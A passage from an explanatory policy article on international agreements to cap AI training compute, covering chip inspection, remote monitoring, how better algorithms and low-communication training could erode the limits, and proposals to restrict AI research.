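Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to fit to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but still let models run, because running a model needs much less communication between chips. But training methods that need little communication, such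 as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, could get around this limit, so the draft would ban research on them.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall by a factor of about 500 in almost six years, and a training run at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be enough to produce a model as good.

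The real margin is much smaller, because Grok 4 was not an efficient model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched it in late 2025 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. If the trend has continued, a training run within the limit could produce a similar model by early 2027. A single discovery can also shorten the wait. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

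An international agency could keep lowering the limit, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes, but the limit would eventually fall to what ordinary home computers can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead ban research into better training methods and faster AI chips, while allowing work on uses such as medicine. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers, whom inspectors could interview and whose jobs they could monitor. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few people working on a new approach with common hardware might escape notice. Many governments and most scientists would find the monitoring of researchers much harder to accept than the counting of chips.

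Belfield accepts the objection that better algorithms would weaken his plan, but points out that existing export controls already encourage developers to manage with less compute. Chinese developers have since been very successful at this, so the objection is stronger now than when he answered it in 2024.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that compute has been the best predictor of an AI model's performance. They suggest that if future systems need far fewer chips, AI inspectors could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was building something forbidden. They call this speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the inspector.

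A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could let them run. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, inspectors would also have to check what people used them for, which is far harder than detecting a training run. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so an agreement signed now would probably need such checks from the start.
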